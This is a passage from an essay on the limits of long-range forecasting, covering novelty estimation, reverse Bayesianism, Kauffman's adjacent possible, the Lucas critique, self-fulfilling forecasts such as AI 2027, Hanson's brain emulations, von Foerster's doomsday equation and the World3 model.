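This works because the next beetle caught is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 40 and compared with the other 39. Ten of the 40 are the only specimens of their species, so the chance that the picked beetle is a novelty, meaning that its species is missing from the rest, is 10 in 40. The next beetle is compared with 40 earlier catches instead of 39. In symbols, if species *j* makes up a share *p*ⱼ of the population, the expected value of *N*₁/*n* is the sum of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)^(*n*−1) over all species. The expected value of the true chance of a novelty is the same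 sum with *n* in place of *n* − 1.

Forty observations still leave a wide margin of error. If another five species had turned up exactly twice, the usual approximation would give a standard error of about 0.10, so the true chance could easily be from 0.05 to 0.45.

The method works only if the naturalist keeps sampling at random from the same population and one catch does not affect the next. Inventions violate both conditions, since one often leads to others. The method is also less reliable over longer horizons. Good and George Toulmin extended it in 1956 to predict how many new species a further sample would contain, but their estimate becomes highly unstable once the new sample is larger than the old one, so forty beetles are a poor basis for predicting the next four thousand even if the population stays constant.

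Forecasters must also decide what counts as a kind. Wood, coal, oil and gas have each in turn been Britain's main fuel. If a forecaster counts each fuel as its own kind, the four draws contain four kinds seen once each, and the estimated probability that the next main source will be new is 4/4, or certainty. If the forecaster classes all four as "things people burn", there is one kind seen four times, and the estimate is zero. Biologists have largely agreed on what a species is for such purposes, but historians of technology have no comparable standard, so forecasters again face Knight's problem of how to group unique events.

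### Making room for a discovery

A forecaster who has left a possibility off the list must eventually add it. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't explain how, because it can only move probability among possibilities already on the list and can never raise a probability from zero. Derbyshire borrows an example from Feduzi and Runde (2014) about a woman estimating the proportion of red balls in an urn she believes to contain only red and black ones. When she draws a yellow ball, she has to write a new list and choose new starting probabilities.

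The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the new probabilities. The possibilities that were already on the list should keep their ratios to one another. If *P* is the old probability and *P*⁺ the new one, then for any two exclusive possibilities *A* and *B* that had positive probability,

*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) = *P*⁺(*A*) / *P*⁺(*B*).

Suppose a forecaster gives coal a probability of 0.6 and petroleum 0.4, then learns of a third possibility and gives it 0.25. The other two share the remaining 0.75 in the same proportions as before, so coal gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and petroleum gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Coal is still one and a half times as likely as petroleum. This rule is called reverse Bayesianism because a Bayesian normally rules possibilities out and divides their probability among those that remain, whereas here the forecaster adds a possibility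 and takes its probability from the existing ones.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, chiefly that a person's preferences among bets on the old possibilities do not change when new ones appear. In their model, the list of possibilities can grow quickly. If two actions can each have either of two consequences, there are four ways things could turn out, and discovering a third consequence raises that to nine.

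They apply a similar rule when people discover a link between things they already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but gave no probability to a link between them.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new outcome should get, and the 0.25 in the coal example was arbitrary. A forecaster who had already set aside 0.25 for surprises could leave the probabilities of coal and petroleum unchanged and take the new outcome's share from that reserve. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, describes an urn in which someone assigns probability 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to "a new colour". When a green ball appears, the person keeps the probabilities of red and blue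 and divides the remaining 1/4 between green and colours not yet seen. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, connects reverse Bayesianism with rules that population biologists use to predict new species.

### Should the old ratios survive?

Philosophers disagree about whether the rule holds in general. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that it often looks sensible. Someone who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be German as French has no obvious reason to change that ratio on realising the film might be a drama. But they argue that a new possibility can change how a person understands the old ones, and that there is then no particular reason to keep the old ratios.

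A forecaster in 1865 might consider coal three times as likely as petroleum to be the main fuel of 1965. If a friend then suggested that small oil-burning engines might one day drive carriages, the forecaster would be right to raise petroleum's chances relative to coal's, despite having only heard an idea. If discoveries regularly have this effect, reverse Bayesianism fails in the cases that matter most to long-range forecasters.

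Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raised a further problem for a general version of the rule and found no plausible restriction to rescue it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replied by separating two stages, in which a person first revises the list of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to the revised list. He thinks philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can judge any rule for the second. This may save the rule in some cases, but the forecaster who has just heard about oil-burning carriages still needs to know which of the old ratios to keep.

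Schipper defends the rule's usefulness but asks why anyone should trust the old ratios after finding that the list behind them was incomplete. He shows that a little doubt about the ratios can be enough to overturn them. Suppose someone always adopts the single most credible view, and is 90 percent confident that two outcomes are equally likely and 10 percent confident that the first is twice as likely. A discovery then splits the favoured view into ten versions that differ only in how they treat the new possibility, with 9 percent confidence in each. The rival view, still at 10 percent, is now the most credible, so the person adopts it. Someone who instead averaged the views by their credibility would keep the same overall odds.

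*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) examines a buyer who writes a contract without knowing all the kinds of seller that exist. Because a seller may reveal new kinds strategically, the buyer in this model keeps the old probability ratios only for kinds the buyer cannot rule out after seeing what the seller chose to disclose. The buyer must also give at least some of the new kinds a positive probability. A forecaster who learns about a technology from the company selling it is in a similar position.

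The experimental evidence covers simpler situations. Schipper reports that he and a colleague tested the assumption that people's attitudes to risk stay the same as their awareness grows, and could not reject it. But their participants learned only of additional lottery prizes, a much smaller change in awareness than learning about electricity.

### How often, but not what

When past and future are alike, then, a forecaster can estimate how often to expect a surprise. Knowing what the surprise will do is another matter, and a decision may depend on it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models a person who knows that their list is incomplete. The person gives unknown outcomes a weight *ξ*, which can differ from one action to another, and a value *v*\*. If *V* is the expected value of the known outcomes, the action is worth

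*ξv*\* + (1 − *ξ*)*V*.

Suppose a project's known outcomes are worth £20 million on average, and unknown outcomes are given a total probability of 0.1. If an unknown outcome would cost £50 million, the project is worth £13 million and should go ahead. If it would cost £500 million, the project is worth minus £32 million. A good record of past surprises might support the 0.1 figure, but it cannot show whether the next surprise will cost about as much as earlier ones.

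A forecaster who knows the chance of a surprise can still put limits on some results of a key-variable forecast. Suppose they give the catch-all for unlisted developments a probability of 0.25 and spread the other 0.75 over a range of listed figures for coal output in 1961. The overall median would fall at the listed figures' 33rd percentile if every unlisted development pushed output below that range, and at their 67th if every one pushed it above, so it must lie in the middle third of the listed distribution. The average has no such limits, since a single unlisted development could move it a long way. The forecaster also cannot name a level that output has a 90 percent chance of staying below, unless output has a physical limit, because the whole 25 percent might lie above any level they choose.

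## Do the variables and the links between them stay the same?

A catch-all covers outcomes that a forecaster failed to list, but the list of variables may also be incomplete. Describing Britain's energy supply in 1865 required figures for coal, wood, wind and water, and by 1965 it also required figures for oil and nuclear power. If an economy keeps producing new things to measure, nobody can write down now the equations that will describe it in a hundred years.

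### The adjacent possible

The American biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Powered flight was not part of it in 1850, because nobody had a light enough engine. By 1900 engineers had built such engines, and several inventors were trying to power aircraft with them. Each new thing makes others possible, so the adjacent possible grows as people explore it.

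Kauffman took his early examples from biology. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) discuss the swim bladder, an organ that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. It probably evolved from lungs. Once fish had swim bladders, organisms such as worms or bacteria could evolve to live inside them. They argue that nobody could have listed such possibilities beforehand, and that therefore no law could have predicted the course of evolution.

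In *Economics for a creative world*, Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2014) apply this argument to economies. They distinguish it from chaos, in which forecasters know all the variables but tiny errors grow. In a standard chaotic equation, an error roughly doubles at each step, so a mistake in the sixteenth decimal place reaches 10^−16 × 2^50, or about 0.1, after fifty steps. An error that size ruins a forecast of a quantity between 0 and 1, but the forecaster still knows which quantity to forecast. In an economy, they say, forecasters don't know even which quantities to forecast.

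Their main example is a screwdriver, which can serve as an aerial for a short-wave radio. Anyone can list that use today, but someone listing it in 1850 would have had to anticipate radio. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, Kauffman (2013) concludes that the uses of a screwdriver are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm can find them all.

This is not quite right, because a computer could print every possible string of letters, shortest first, and a description of the radio aerial would eventually appear. But there are about 10^143 strings of a hundred letters and spaces, and the computer would have no way to separate workable uses from nonsense. People in 1850 lacked a way to recognise the good uses before the rest of the technology existed, which limits a forecaster in much the same way as being unable to list them.

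Koppl and colleagues also describe a Japanese company, BookScan. Its founder, Yusuke Ohki, had 2,000 books cluttering his Tokyo apartment, so he scanned them into his iPad. He then turned this into a service for other people, and competitors soon followed. A forecaster in 2000 would have needed to know how many people would own tabl​et computers, how many books they would own and what floor space in Tokyo would cost to predict the company's sales. Hardly anyone had a tablet then, and nobody had a reason to relate the price of floor space to computers.

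The example is less radical than the screwdriver, since people scanned books before the iPad existed. A forecast of Japan's total income could also have left BookScan out without much harm. Forecasters who use a few variables usually defend their method by arguing that they follow totals, which include new goods as they appear.

Koppl and colleagues answer that economists have to change how they calculate a total when new goods arrive, and the total may then behave differently. They cite an estimate that the Yanomami people of the Amazon have about 300 kinds of goods and New Yorkers about 10 billion. Any single figure for how much richer New Yorkers are depends heavily on how someone values goods the Yanomami have never had. Over ten years, statisticians can link one year's goods to the next without much trouble, so this objection matters mainly for long-run forecasts.

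The economist Pavel Pelikan suggested that causes in an economy might be probabilistic. Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2015) replied that there would still be changes that nobody can state in advance. Koppl and Kauffman have since worked with Abigail Devereaux on an economic theory that copes with what they call "unlistability", in *Creative evolution in economics* (2024). Koppl and colleagues still think some things can be predicted. Biologists can predict that pests will become resistant to pesticides, and economists may be able to predict similarly broad patterns.

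### When people change their behaviour

The links between variables can change even if the variables stay the same. In the 1960s economists used equations estimated from past data to compare government policies. The American economist Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the numbers in these equations reflect how people behave, which depends on the policies they expect, so a new policy changes the numbers. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

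Lucas illustrated it with a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such a credit by assuming that companies expected it to last. But a company that expects a credit to disappear has more reason to buy at once. In Lucas's model, the extra equipment that companies want when a credit begins is proportional to

1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *δ*),

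where *r* is the cost of capital and *δ* is the share of equipment that wears out each year. If there is a credit this year, *p* is the probability that there will be one next year. If there is none this year, that probability is *q*.

Lucas used *r* = 0.14 and *δ* = 0.15. A credit that companies expect to be permanent (*p* = 1, *q* = 0) gives 0.29. A credit of the same size that lasts one year and returns after about five years without one (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.2) gives 1.31, about four and a half times as much. Lucas thought the true ratio would be somewhat smaller, because companies need time to adjust.

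He made the same point about the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his account, producers who see their prices rise mistake part of the general inflation for stronger demand for their own goods, so they produce more. If inflation stays high, people come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Tabor notes in *Fixed Models in a Changing World* that researchers who look for breaks in the curve often find several. For example, after the 2008 financial crisis inflation fell less than the curve implied, and in the 2010s it rose less than implied.

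Lucas thought that short-term forecasts mostly escape his critique, because forecasters can keep adjusting their equations. Over longer horizons the errors build up. Suppose an economy's growth rate drifts at random, typically by 0.1 percentage points a year, and a forecaster knows only today's rate. After *h* years, the typical error in the logarithm of the economy's size is

0.001 × √(1² + 2² + … + *h*²).

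This is about 2 percent after ten years. After a hundred years it is 0.58, so the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8.

Lucas's remedy was for governments to announce and follow fixed rules, so that economists could learn how people respond to each one. This doesn't help with inventions, which follow no announced rule. Tabor and the economist Roman Frydman instead build models in which the numbers can change in ways no one can foresee, but only within set bounds. This gives a range of outcomes, but economists cannot tell from past data whether a future technology will push the numbers outside those bounds.

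### Forecasts that change the outcome

People respond to forecasts as well as to policies. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario, narrates how AI might overtake human researchers within a few years. In Reboot's interview *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, objected that such a smooth story makes one future look inevitable and discourages readers from trying to change it. She wanted the forecasters to identify what drives AI progress and explain how people could alter it. She compared the scenario to venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts money that helps it succeed.

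Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Huang that he and his co-authors did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and doubted they had that much influence. He also thought policy recommendations would make more sense to people who had first seen where events were heading by default. Huang suspects he underrates his influence.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect that publishing a forecast has on the outcome. Suppose a country would burn 240 million tons of coal in a future year without a published forecast, but people burn one ton less for every five tons forecast. A forecast of *p* million tons then leads to consumption of 240 − 0.2*p*. Publishing 240 leads to consumption of 192, so the forecast is wrong, but publishing 200 leads to consumption of 200. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a forecast that stays correct after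 publication exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. To find it, the forecaster has to know how readers will react.

Huang's venture capital example is harder to deal with. If investors' expectations decide whether a technology succeeds, then a forecast of success or a forecast of failure would come true once investors believed it. The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between the two, and Huang is right that the choice is partly about which future people want. It is hard to know whether AI 2027 is such a case, because its readers include both people who build AI and people who want to slow it down.

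### Looking instead of reasoning

Ege Erdil, who worked on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI before co-founding the company Mechanize, made a more general objection on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 (*AGI is still 30 years away*). He said the world contains an "enormous amount of richness and detail" that people have to see because they cannot deduce it. He argued that people who know little about a subject simplify it and then trust deductions from the simplified version. His co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower did increase enormously, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed.

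Erdil's main example is the bombing of Britain. Before the Second World War, the British government expected hundreds of thousands of casualties in the first few weeks. According to Erdil, there were fewer than that in the whole six years. Defenders shot down daytime bombers, and night bombers mostly missed their targets. Firefighters put out more fires than planners had expected, and aircraft were too expensive to lose in such numbers. Patel objected that a single raid on Tokyo killed 84,000 people. Erdil replied that such destruction took years, but the planners had expected it within weeks.

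The planners made a key-variable forecast by multiplying the tonnage of bombs they expected by about 50 casualties per ton, a rate they took from raids on Britain in the First World War. They had used evidence, but it came from only a few raids, and air defence had since changed. The example therefore shows a changed link between tonnage and casualties more clearly than it shows a failure of pure reasoning. Germany also waited a year before it began bombing British cities heavily, which the planners could not have predicted from any casualty rate.

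Erdil and Besiroglu still expect AI to bring extremely fast economic growth, because it would end the shortage of human labour. Erdil can hold both views if he is confident only about the general course of events. He told Patel, for instance, that predicting that some countries will do better than others is much easier than predicting which ones.

### Patterns without details

The economist F. A. Hayek made a similar distinction in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He thought that physics had advanced quickly because its laws depend on "comparatively few variables". Prices and wages depend on what millions of people know about their own circumstances, and no observer can collect all of that knowledge. Economists therefore tend to treat whatever they can measure as important.

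Hayek compared the economist to someone watching a ball game between equally skilled players. To predict the result, the spectator would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment. But a spectator who knows the rules can soon tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called such forecasts "pattern predictions", and they can be proved false. For example, his theory implied that a general rise in wages would cause unemployment if the money supply stayed constant. Anyone could check whether this happened, though the theory could not be used to predict how many people would be out of work.

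Hayek's position gives less support to forecasting from a few key variables than it may seem to. A forecast of national income in 2100 leaves out the details, but it is still a number, and Hayek attacked economists for deriving numbers from a few measured totals. Lardner's forecast that something would replace coal is closer to a pattern prediction, because it gave no quantity or date.

### Counting inventions without naming them

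Kauffman himself has helped to put numbers on the growth of novelty. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, a group that included him, count the kinds of goods in the world without naming any. People make new goods by modifying an existing one or by combining two, three or four. If *M* is the number of kinds today, the number added in the next period is

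*P* × [*α*₁*M* + *α*₂C(*M*, 2) + *α*₃C(*M*, 3) + *α*₄C(*M*, 4)].

Here C(*M*, 2) is the number of possible pairs, C(*M*, 3) the number of groups of three, and so on. *P* times each *α* is the chance that a modification or combination of that size produces something worth making. Going from ten goods to a hundred raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 4,950, and the number of groups of four from 210 to about 3.9 million. The number of goods therefore grows slowly for a very long time and then extremely fast. With suitable parameters, the model roughly reproduces world output from AD 1 to 2015, and in the model an industrial revolution always happens eventually.

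Koppl and colleagues present the model as an explanation of the past and are wary of using it to predict. They recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted an explosive curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth started to slow around 1970, and about 8.3 billion people were alive on the projected date.

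Other work on the equation suggests they are right to be cautious. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) studies several versions of it. In the simplest, every combination succeeds, and two goods become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. The next number is far larger than the count of particles in the observable universe. If only one combination in a hundred succeeds, the total explodes at step 85, and if only one in ten thousand does, it explodes at step 7,800. So the model predicts the shape of the curve, but the date of the explosion depends on a success rate that nobody can measure well.

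In another version, goods also develop individually, and the total grows by a steady 1 percent per step for about 210 steps before it explodes. Cortês and colleagues note that the steady phase gives almost no warning of what follows. A forecaster who had data from only the first 200 steps would reasonably extend the trend and miss the explosion.

Loreto, Servedio and colleagues (2017) tested a different model of the adjacent possible more directly in *Dynamics on expanding spaces*. In their model, someone draws coloured balls from an urn. Each ball goes back with extra copies of itself, and the first time a colour is drawn, several entirely new colours go in as well. The model predicts that the number of different colours seen after *n* draws grows in proportion to *n*^*γ*, with *γ* below 1 when the extra copies outnumber the new colours. They compared the model's predictions with Wikipedia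 edits, online tags, words in texts and the songs people listened to. In a large collection of books, *γ* was about 0.45, so a text twice as long contains about 1.37 times as many different words.

Novelty becomes rarer in this model but grows explosively in the other. Both can be true, because the first model measures new things per draw and the second measures them per unit of time, and people may be making more draws every year. The data also consist mostly of things that were new only to a particular text or listener, such as a word that already existed, so they are little help in understanding inventions on the scale of electricity. Still, Kauffman and his colleagues have written an equation for the number of goods in an economy, which weakens his claim that nobody can write equations for a creative economy, though their equation can't be used to predict what the goods will be.

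### Limits that no invention removes

No economy can contain more kinds of goods than there are particles to make them from, so the explosion in the model must eventually stop. Such limits hold whatever people invent. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts of energy, and the Earth receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight after ln(8,700) / ln(1.02), or about 460 years. Even perfect fusion reactors would not remove this limit, because the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet would become too hot well before then.

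A forecaster can rely on this limit, but it is too distant to help with the next century. It applies to energy use, not income, and Britain's income has grown much faster than its energy use since the 1880s. People can also easily mistake an ordinary shortage for a physical limit. Hull's estimate of Britain's coal set a maximum on how much coal the country could burn, but not on how much energy it could use.

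### The Age of Em

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the fullest defence of forecasting from a few assumptions in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes one new technology: engineers learn to scan a human brain in detail and run a cheap working copy on a computer, before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He calls each copy an "em", short for emulation, and uses standard economics and other established sciences to work out how ems would live.

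He concludes that ems earn just enough to pay for their own hardware. Suppose it costs £1 an hour to run an emulated accountant, and firms pay accountants £20. Anyone who runs another copy makes a profit of £19 an hour, so people keep making copies until the wage is barely above £1. Humans cannot live on such wages and have to rely on investments or other income.

Hanson also concluded that most ems would live in a few very dense cities, because ems who work together would have to be close together. He expected a typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a human. Light takes two thirds of a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back, which would feel to such an em like two thirds of a second. A reply from the other side of the world would seem to take about two minutes.

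Hanson chose emulations partly because they would have human minds, so what social scientists know about people should still apply. Scholars explain a great deal about farming and industrial societies from a few facts about their technology, and he saw no reason why the same theories should fail for future societies. He also pointed to old forecasts that had done well, such as those the American engineer John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later. He limited his claims to the first era of emulations, which he thought might last only a year or two.

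Many critics of Hanson's *The Age of Em* expected other kinds of AI to arrive before brain emulation. Events since 2016 have favoured them, because language models now write software and hold conversations, while nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The book can still be correct about what cheap emulation would lead to, but its forecast depends on Hanson having picked the right technology from all those that could come next, which nobody can list.

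Human nature also seems unlikely to stay the same while one technology changes so much else. People who can copy a mind might learn to edit it, and heavily edited copies might not behave like the people economists have studied. Hanson expected only small edits at first, because brains are hard to understand. Wages would also stay higher if governments restricted copying. Hanson answered that places that allowed copying would quickly outgrow the others.

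The more steps a conclusion needs, the less we should trust it. If ten steps each have a 90 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Hanson's conclusion about wages needs fewer steps than most of the conclusions in his book. It requires only workers that anyone can copy cheaply and legally, whether or not they are emulations. Despite his doubts about abstract reasoning, Erdil told Patel that he too expects human wages to fall eventually, once AI systems can do the same work for less.

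## What happened to the famous long-range models?

Nobody can check Hanson's forecast yet, but three older ones have had time to succeed or fail. They are the 1960 equation that gave an infinite world population on 13 November 2026, the World3 model, and a bet about the prices of five metals. All three started from a growing population and derived a physical consequence.

### The population equation

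Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, assumed the opposite for humans, because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may develop better technology. In their equation, the growth rate rises with the number of people, *N*:

(1/*N*) d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*).

The solution is

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*,

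where *t* is the date and *t*₀ is the date at which *N* becomes infinite.

They collected 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, set the 1958 figure aside, and chose the constants that best fitted the rest. This gave *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, *K* = 1.79 × 10^11 and *k* = 0.99. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent.

When *k* is close to 1, a population twice as large has twice the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting in 1960, the doublings take about 33 years, 17 years, 8 years and so on. Infinitely many doublings add up to only 67 years, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

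The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. But the growth rate had fallen below the formula's in the mid-1970s. In 1970 the population was growing by about 2.1 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent in the formula. By 1990 the actual rate had fallen to about 1.7 percent, while the formula's had risen to 2.7 percent. Anyone who compared growth rates could have seen the problem nearly twenty years before it showed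 in the totals.

The choice of day was a joke. The fitted value falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

### Why the curve fitted, and why it stopped

For most of history, larger populations grew faster. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that until the early 1970s, both population and surplus output per person (output beyond what people need to survive) followed this kind of explosive curve. A plausible reason is that more people made more inventions, which produced more food and kept more children alive.

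Even so, the relation had not been constant over the two thousand years that von Foerster and his colleagues treated as uniform. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted data going back to 10,000 BC and found that von Foerster's curve describes only the period from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, the population followed a slower curve, which would have led to about 0.8 billion people today. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

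A close fit also did not determine when the curve would reach infinity. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette, using data up to 2000, fitted the same kind of curve with infinity in 2030, 2040 or 2050 by slightly adjusting the exponent.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought their extrapolation was modest because it went only 4 percent beyond the last observation in years. But it took the population from under 3 billion to infinity, far beyond any population whose behaviour anyone had observed.

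The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and the birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). Fewer children died, so parents needed fewer births to have the family they wanted. Contraception became easier to get, and girls stayed in school longer. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

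The forecast failed mainly because a relation changed. The equation included the right variable, the number of people, but more people and better technology stopped producing faster growth. It also left out a variable, how many children people wanted.

Yakovenko added a term that stops the predicted population from becoming infinite, so that it peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. The world had already passed that figure by November 2026, and the United Nations expects growth to continue into the 2080s. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but the peak still looks too low. The added term does not explain why people have fewer children, so it gives little reason to trust the new date.

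### How seriously did they mean it?

The paper's subtitle makes its claim conditional on the population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed further conditions, including no nuclear war and an unlimited supply of food. Von Foerster and his colleagues later defended themselves in an article called "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* dates to 1962. Jevons's readers missed this distinction between projections and forecasts. But von Foerster and his colleagues had blurred it themselves by writing that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

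Rocha (2026), who discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that it was tongue-in-cheek. In his account, von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to, and to see that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. Von Foerster's paper supports the first point better than the second. It ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family, though it says this would be extraordinarily difficult.

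The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that von Foerster was a trained magician who never publicly admitted he was putting on an act. When *Science* sent him a joking letter about the article, he mistook it for criticism and wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it in a hurry. MacEachern found no document showing for certain what von Foerster intended, but the proposal to halve the birth rate makes the most sense as part of a warning.

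The essay *Forecasting the Future?* argues that articles and books about overpopulation are part of the feedback that limits it. There is some evidence for this. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced part of the case for China's one-child policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had come across European population models inspired by *The Limits to Growth*. But the number of children per woman in China had already fallen by more than half in the ten years before the policy began in 1980, and birth rates also fell in many countries that never adopted such a policy.

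### World3

Donella Meadows and three colleagues published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, scientists and officials. Their model, World3, built on earlier work by Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It tracks five main quantities: population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) also lists fertility, mortality and services per person among its variables. The simulation starts in 1900 and repeatedly calculates how each quantity will change, given the current values of the others.

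The loop that causes the best-known collapse starts with mining. Industry uses the richest deposits first, so it later needs more machinery to extract each ton. In World3, mining uses 5 percent of industrial capital while at least 60 percent of the original resources remain, 10 percent when half remain and 50 percent when only 30 percent remain. Capital used for mining cannot produce other goods, including new machines.

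A simplified calculation shows how growth then turns into decline. In World3, £3 of capital outside mining produces £1 of output a year, and capital lasts 14 years on average, so about 7.1 percent wears out annually. Suppose industry reinvests 30 percent of its output. If mining takes a share *f* of the capital, new investment each year equals

0.30 × (1 − *f*) / 3

of the capital stock. When *f* is 5 percent, investment is 9.5 percent and capital grows by 2.4 percent a year. When *f* is 50 percent, investment is only 5 percent and capital shrinks by 2.1 percent a year. Farms then get less fertiliser and fewer machines, health services decline, and eventually more people die.

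The "standard run" assumes no major change in policy or behaviour. Industry and food production decline first, and population keeps growing for a while before it falls too. A commentary published by Resilience puts the industrial downturn in the mid-2020s and the population downturn in the mid-2030s. Doubling the initial resources lets growth last longer, but pollution then causes the collapse. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) describes this feedback loop, in which industrial pollution reduces food production and therefore population growth.

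Meadows and her colleagues said that the runs showed general patterns of behaviour and were not exact predictions. Many readers nevertheless remembered the book for a table of how long known reserves would last. If reserves equal *s* years of current use and use grows at a rate *r*, they last

ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*

years. Known copper reserves equalled 36 years of use, but with use growing at 4.6 percent a year they would last only 21. The table also gave 48 years for reserves five times as large. Critics later quoted the shortest times as failed predictions. The book had not forecast that copper would run out in 1993, but the figures did show how little known reserves reveal about the long run. Companies kept exploring, and known copper reserves are now about three times what they were then.

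### Adding technical progress

In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex published a book-length reply, *Models of Doom*. In it, the economist Christopher Freeman called World3 "Malthus with a computer", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would outrun food. The group reran the model with steady improvements in finding and recycling resources and in controlling pollution. Improvements of around 1 or 2 percent a year were enough to postpone the collapse indefinitely.

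*The Limits to Growth* had included runs with better technology, but these mostly assumed a single large improvement. If an invention cuts resource use per unit of output to a quarter and output grows by 4 percent a year, total use returns to its old level after ln(4) / 0.04, or about 35 years. Steady improvement offsets some or all of the growth every year. World3 starts with enough resources for about 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If output grows by 3 percent a year and technology stays the same, the supply lasts 71 years by the reserve formula. If use per unit of output also falls by 2 percent a year, it lasts 125 years. If output grows by 2 percent and use per unit falls by 3 percent, all future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at the 1970 rate, so the supply never runs out.

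Meadows and her colleagues answered that technology costs money and takes time to spread, and that nobody had shown it could keep improving at a constant rate. In the 2004 edition of their book, they let technology in the model improve by up to 4 percent a year, with costs and delays. When enough kinds of technology improved together, the simulation avoided a sudden collapse, although the costs eventually reduced living standards. The dispute is therefore about whether technology improves fast enough to keep up with growth, and the model can't settle it because its users have to supply the rate of improvement.

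In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), the economist William Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not estimated the relations in his earlier model from data, and had left out technical progress and the prices that lead people to economise on scarce materials. He also objected that the model's population grew faster as people became better off, although growth had slowed in rich countries. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had tested this link with everything else held constant, whereas food, crowding and pollution change together in real countries. The objection applies less to World3, in which families want fewer children as industry develops.

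In 1992 Nordhaus estimated that limited resources would slow growth by a few tenths of a percentage point a year in an economy where people can substitute capital and better technology for them. His estimate also depends on a few parameters, especially how easily people can replace resources. Replacing them is fairly easy in his model and very hard in World3, which is most of the reason his model produces slightly slower growth and World3 produces collapse.

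### Thirty and fifty years of data

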